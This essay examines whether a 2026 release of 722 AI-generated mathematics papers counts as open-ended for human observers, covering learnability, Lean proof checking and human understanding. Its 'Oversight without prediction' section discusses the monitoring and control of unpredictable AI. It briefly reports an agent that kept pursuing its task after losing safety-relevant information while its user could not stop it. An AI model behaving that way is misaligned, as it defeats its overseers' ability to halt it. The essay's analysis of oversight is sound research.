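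Hughes and colleagues also forecast that scaling on passive data, meaning material that people had already produced, would soon plateau. This is harder to judge because AI companies now also train models by trial and error, rewarding answers that score well. Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's model, so they can't tell how much of its ability came from each kind of training. Progress didn't plateau, but the companies had moved beyond passive data, as Hughes and colleagues recommended.

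### The research student in 2026

The 2024 paper's informal example is a research student who reads another laboratory's papers. There is now a close real counterpart, in which AI writes the papers and any mathematician outside the company could be the student.

Whether the papers are novel for the student depends on what she tries to predict. OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is hard to compute even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career and never doubted the conjecture, though many of her colleagues did. If Moshkovitz had put its probability at 95% and a sceptical colleague had put it at 30%, then on learning that it is true, she would be surprised by 0.07 bits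 and the colleague by 1.7.

But Moshkovitz described the proof as using a bizarre new code, unlike the ones specialists already knew. If she had scored her predictions of methods, this proof's method would have surprised her enormously. Similarly, Pagel (2026) observes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that almost nobody thought the Riemann hypothesis was false, so the news that it is true was nearly the least interesting part.

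Learnability requires earlier papers to help with later ones, and some papers in the release do build on others. Leech and colleagues report that four other papers in it cite the zeta-function result. Another paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof depends on two other new results from the release, and a student who had studied them would presumably find it easier to follow.

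Nobody has tested whether reading earlier papers helps a student predict the methods of a later one. A test would give earlier papers to some students but not others, then ask both groups to predict the later paper's methods. Someone would also have to choose the order of the papers, because OpenAI published them all at once. Students might find them learnable when reading from easiest to hardest, but not in random order.

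The number of papers is another obstacle. At one a week, a student would need almost 14 years to read all 722. The definition assumes that the observer takes in every artifact, and under the strict form of learnability each one must improve her predictions, which a paper she never reads can't do. A system could therefore stop being open-ended for her because it produces too much, even if she could understand any paper she picked up.

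### Who posed the problems and who chose them

People posed the problems, some of them more than a century ago. In the collection of reactions from Proofs and Prompts, Henry Wilton called open problems a resource the community had built up over decades or centuries, and wrote that "the value they have is the value we have given them". So the model was working on questions mathematicians already cared about, much as AlphaGo played a game people already found worth studying.

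Each problem also had an end state for the model to reach, a proof or disproof, but the supply of problems doesn't end as long as somebody keeps adding to it. Nicholas Williams pointed out in the same collection that mathematicians not only solve problems but also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. The October release provides little evidence about whether a model can take over that work.

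OpenAI chose which problems to try and what to publish. Wilton complained that the company hadn't shared how it selected the problems or how often its attempts failed. The model fully or partly succeeded on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or about 9%, which partly answers the complaint about failures. But these figures don't explain how OpenAI selected the problems, and a student who sees only the successes can't learn which methods the model tried without success on the others.

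Estimates of how important the results are also depend on whose list of problems is used. Leech and colleagues note that the release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. AI models produced that ranking, so here too models judged in place of people.

Mathematicians disagreed over whether anyone should have done this work without being asked. The Association for Human Mathematics stated that "mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson replied that open problems are there for anyone to solve, even a hated corporation. He seems right that posing a problem in public doesn't give someone a veto over who solves it. But the complaint reflects a real division of labour, in which mathematicians had decided which questions were worth asking and a company decided when they would get the answers.

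### What a proof checker settles

About 45% of the papers came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, who wrote it, set out four questions to ask about any such code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises them: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean itself. Buzzard noted in November that nobody had yet run the available tests on many of the October results.

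Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed on all four counts. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, and experts had vetted it there. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved that statement, and several proof checkers accepted the result.

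The standard for correctness was fixed, public and independent of anyone's taste. It didn't measure whether a result was interesting, which depended on the choice of problems. Lean, the proof checker, will accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 as readily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

A correct Lean proof may also differ from the written proof people read. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's earlier result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They found that the Lean proof didn't match the written proof published with it. A student who studied the written version would be learning from an argument the computer hadn't checked.

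Alpöge's proof was correct but had no readable version. On the day he released it, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI, that aimed to prove a more general form of the same hypothesis. People could read this draft, but within about eight hours several had reported problems they found with the help of AI models.

### Who can learn from the answers

*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a remark by the mathematician William Thurston that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. By that standard, a correct proof still has to be understood. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs yet.

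On her first attempt to read the paper, Moshkovitz found it so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and she used OpenAI's model Astra to piece together key claims from different parts of it. Yet she also wrote that there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens", and still suspected that a more natural proof might exist. Mok Jin-seok had likewise compared AlphaGo to an alien before he got used to it. Moshkovitz's one evening with a difficult paper is not much evidence that specialists will fail to get used to AI mathematics.

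The Riemann proof, with about 17 million lines of code and no accompanying paper, is a harder case. Alpöge first said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, but later called this a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages and reports that Alpöge expected most of it to be unnecessary.

He was apparently right. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this version also passed all the checks. Rubinstein had also begun a guide to the proof for human readers, written with three AI systems. Its 265-page second draft derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and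 two estimates. The draft reduces the inequality to thirteen further statements but proves none of them outright, so it doesn't give human readers a complete proof.

A smaller example, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, went better. The conjecture says that if a map uses polynomials to send each point of space to another point, and a certain determinant of its derivatives is a non-zero constant, then another polynomial map can undo it. In July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that this is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. People can therefore easily be sure that the counterexample is correct, and still have a reason to study how anyone could have arrived at it, as Tao set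 out to do.

Tao used the same idea of digestion to rank three AI-assisted results in November, according to Torres. He put a readable proof about fluids first, a readable but incomplete proof second, and the Lean-only Riemann proof last. Most of the October results are less like the Jacobian case, since Leech and colleagues count only 78 of the 372 as counterexamples.

The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote in *Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier for authors to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For its 2027 meeting, it requires a video in which an author explains each submission. In the terms of the 2024 definition, the committee wants evidence that at least one human observer has learned something from the artifact. The requirement makes it harder to submit a result that no human has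 followed, but a fluent explanation of one paper doesn't show that the author could predict the next.

Better tools can raise the limit without removing it. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates that AI makes him about 50% more productive at mathematics, even though it often does in minutes what would have taken him hours. If doing mathematics includes understanding it, there is a limit to how fast a human can do it, however good the AI is. dynomight still thinks the work could go much faster than it does now with a human in the loop.

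Using AI as a tutor also makes it less clear who the observer is. Moshkovitz, working with Astra, may be able to learn from papers that she couldn't follow alone. If she checks its explanations and understands the method, she is still the one who learns. But if Astra predicts the next proof and she merely reports the prediction, the pair might satisfy the formula while she learns nothing. Aaronson mentions the extreme case, in which people also leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI models. Mathematics might then stay open-ended for the models long after it has stopped being so for people.

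### Oversight without prediction

In 2020, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman asked in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* whether anyone could control the creativity of open-ended systems productively and predictably. Sheth and colleagues apply the observer-based definition from 2024 to this question. They read the novelty condition as implying that, for any observer, there will always be future artifacts that are less predictable. They conclude that open-ended AI is intrinsically unpredictable, which limits people's ability to anticipate harm.

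"Any observer" is too strong, since the condition applies only to an observer who finds the system novel. The alien in the aircraft example could predict every design. Unpredictable methods also don't imply unpredictable harm. Suppose an overseer scores only her predictions of whether each new proof is correct. If every proof must pass a reliable checker before publication, she can predict correctness almost perfectly even if the methods baffle her. Sheth and colleagues' conclusion needs a further premise, that harm is among the features that become harder to predict.

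That premise will often be true. Sheth and colleagues give the example of a discovery that enables a dangerous biological agent. Their warning is strongest in fields like biology, where no equivalent of Lean can certify a discovery as harmless, and an overseer who doesn't know what kind of discovery to expect may not know what to check.

Learnability partly offsets the warning, because it requires an overseer's forecast of any given artifact to improve as she sees more of the artifacts before it. The definition sets no minimum for this improvement, and a tiny one the day before a disaster wouldn't help her. Still, she can to some extent follow a system that is open-ended for her. She should worry more when she stops learning from it, but by then the system no longer counts as open-ended for her. A safety rule that covered only systems that are open-ended for humans would therefore stop applying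 when people could no longer follow what the system was doing.

Sheth and colleagues also contrast open-ended AI with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system maximises a fixed reward. Someone who knows the reward can at least expect the system to favour behaviour that earns it. Sheth and colleagues write that open-ended AI lacks such a stabilising objective, and add that many systems are under explicit pressure to produce novelty. But this pressure is a selection rule that somebody wrote. If a system rewards novelty as novelty search does, an overseer can read the distance formula and predict that the system will leave the places it has already visited, though she can't tell from the formula where it will go next.

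The difference in predictability is therefore real, but it comes from how much an observer can infer about the outcome from the objective, not from the absence of one. Even a fixed goal may allow the observer to infer little. In the Unique Games case, OpenAI's model had a definite statement to prove, and how it got there still astonished a leading specialist. An unchanged objective was part of the problem in one failure that Sheth and colleagues describe, in which an agent kept pursuing its task objective after losing information relevant to safety, while its user couldn't stop it remotely.

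For oversight, this suggests asking developers for their selection rules, including any novelty measure or model judge, even when they say a system has no objective. It also suggests relying on checks of finished artifacts wherever good checks exist, since these work even when nobody can predict the artifact. Neither method covers everything, so people need to be able to stop the system without understanding what it has produced.

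### Which humans?

The people involved in the October release differed in what they could see and what they wanted, although the discussion above treats "the human observer" as one person.

Individual mathematicians saw the finished papers, and they could divide the reading among themselves. If 100 specialists each read one paper a week, they would finish all 722 in less than two months. The community might then learn from the whole collection, although no member had read more than eight papers. Whether this makes the system open-ended for humans depends on whether a community counts as an observer. It can if its members explain the papers to one another well enough for other specialists to use them, which requires work beyond the two months of reading.

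OpenAI's staff had access to the model and to thousands of attempts that the public hasn't seen, whereas outsiders received prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. A researcher at OpenAI might learn to predict the model's next methods by comparing failures with successes, when an equally able student elsewhere could not. The system could then be learnable for OpenAI but not for mathematicians elsewhere, only because of what OpenAI chose to release.

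OpenAI also had the power to act on its judgement. An independent advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI followed the group's advice on publication but not this request. OpenAI said such tests help it develop tools for science. Both the group and OpenAI were human observers of the same system, but only OpenAI's standard determined what the model worked on.

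Mathematicians also disagree among themselves. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász argues that the goal should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether the discoveries come from humans, AI or both. A mathematician who cares mainly about slowly reaching an insight herself could read the same papers and feel that she had lost something. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results, which would serve Juhász's goal better than that mathematician's.

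A government would probably score yet another set of features. It might care a great deal about whether a result weakens encryption or helps someone build a weapon, and not at all about whether a proof uses a new kind of code. It would have to judge from the same public papers as the student unless it had a legal right to see more. If it could also examine the failed attempts and the unreleased model, it might find the system easier to predict than any outside mathematician does.
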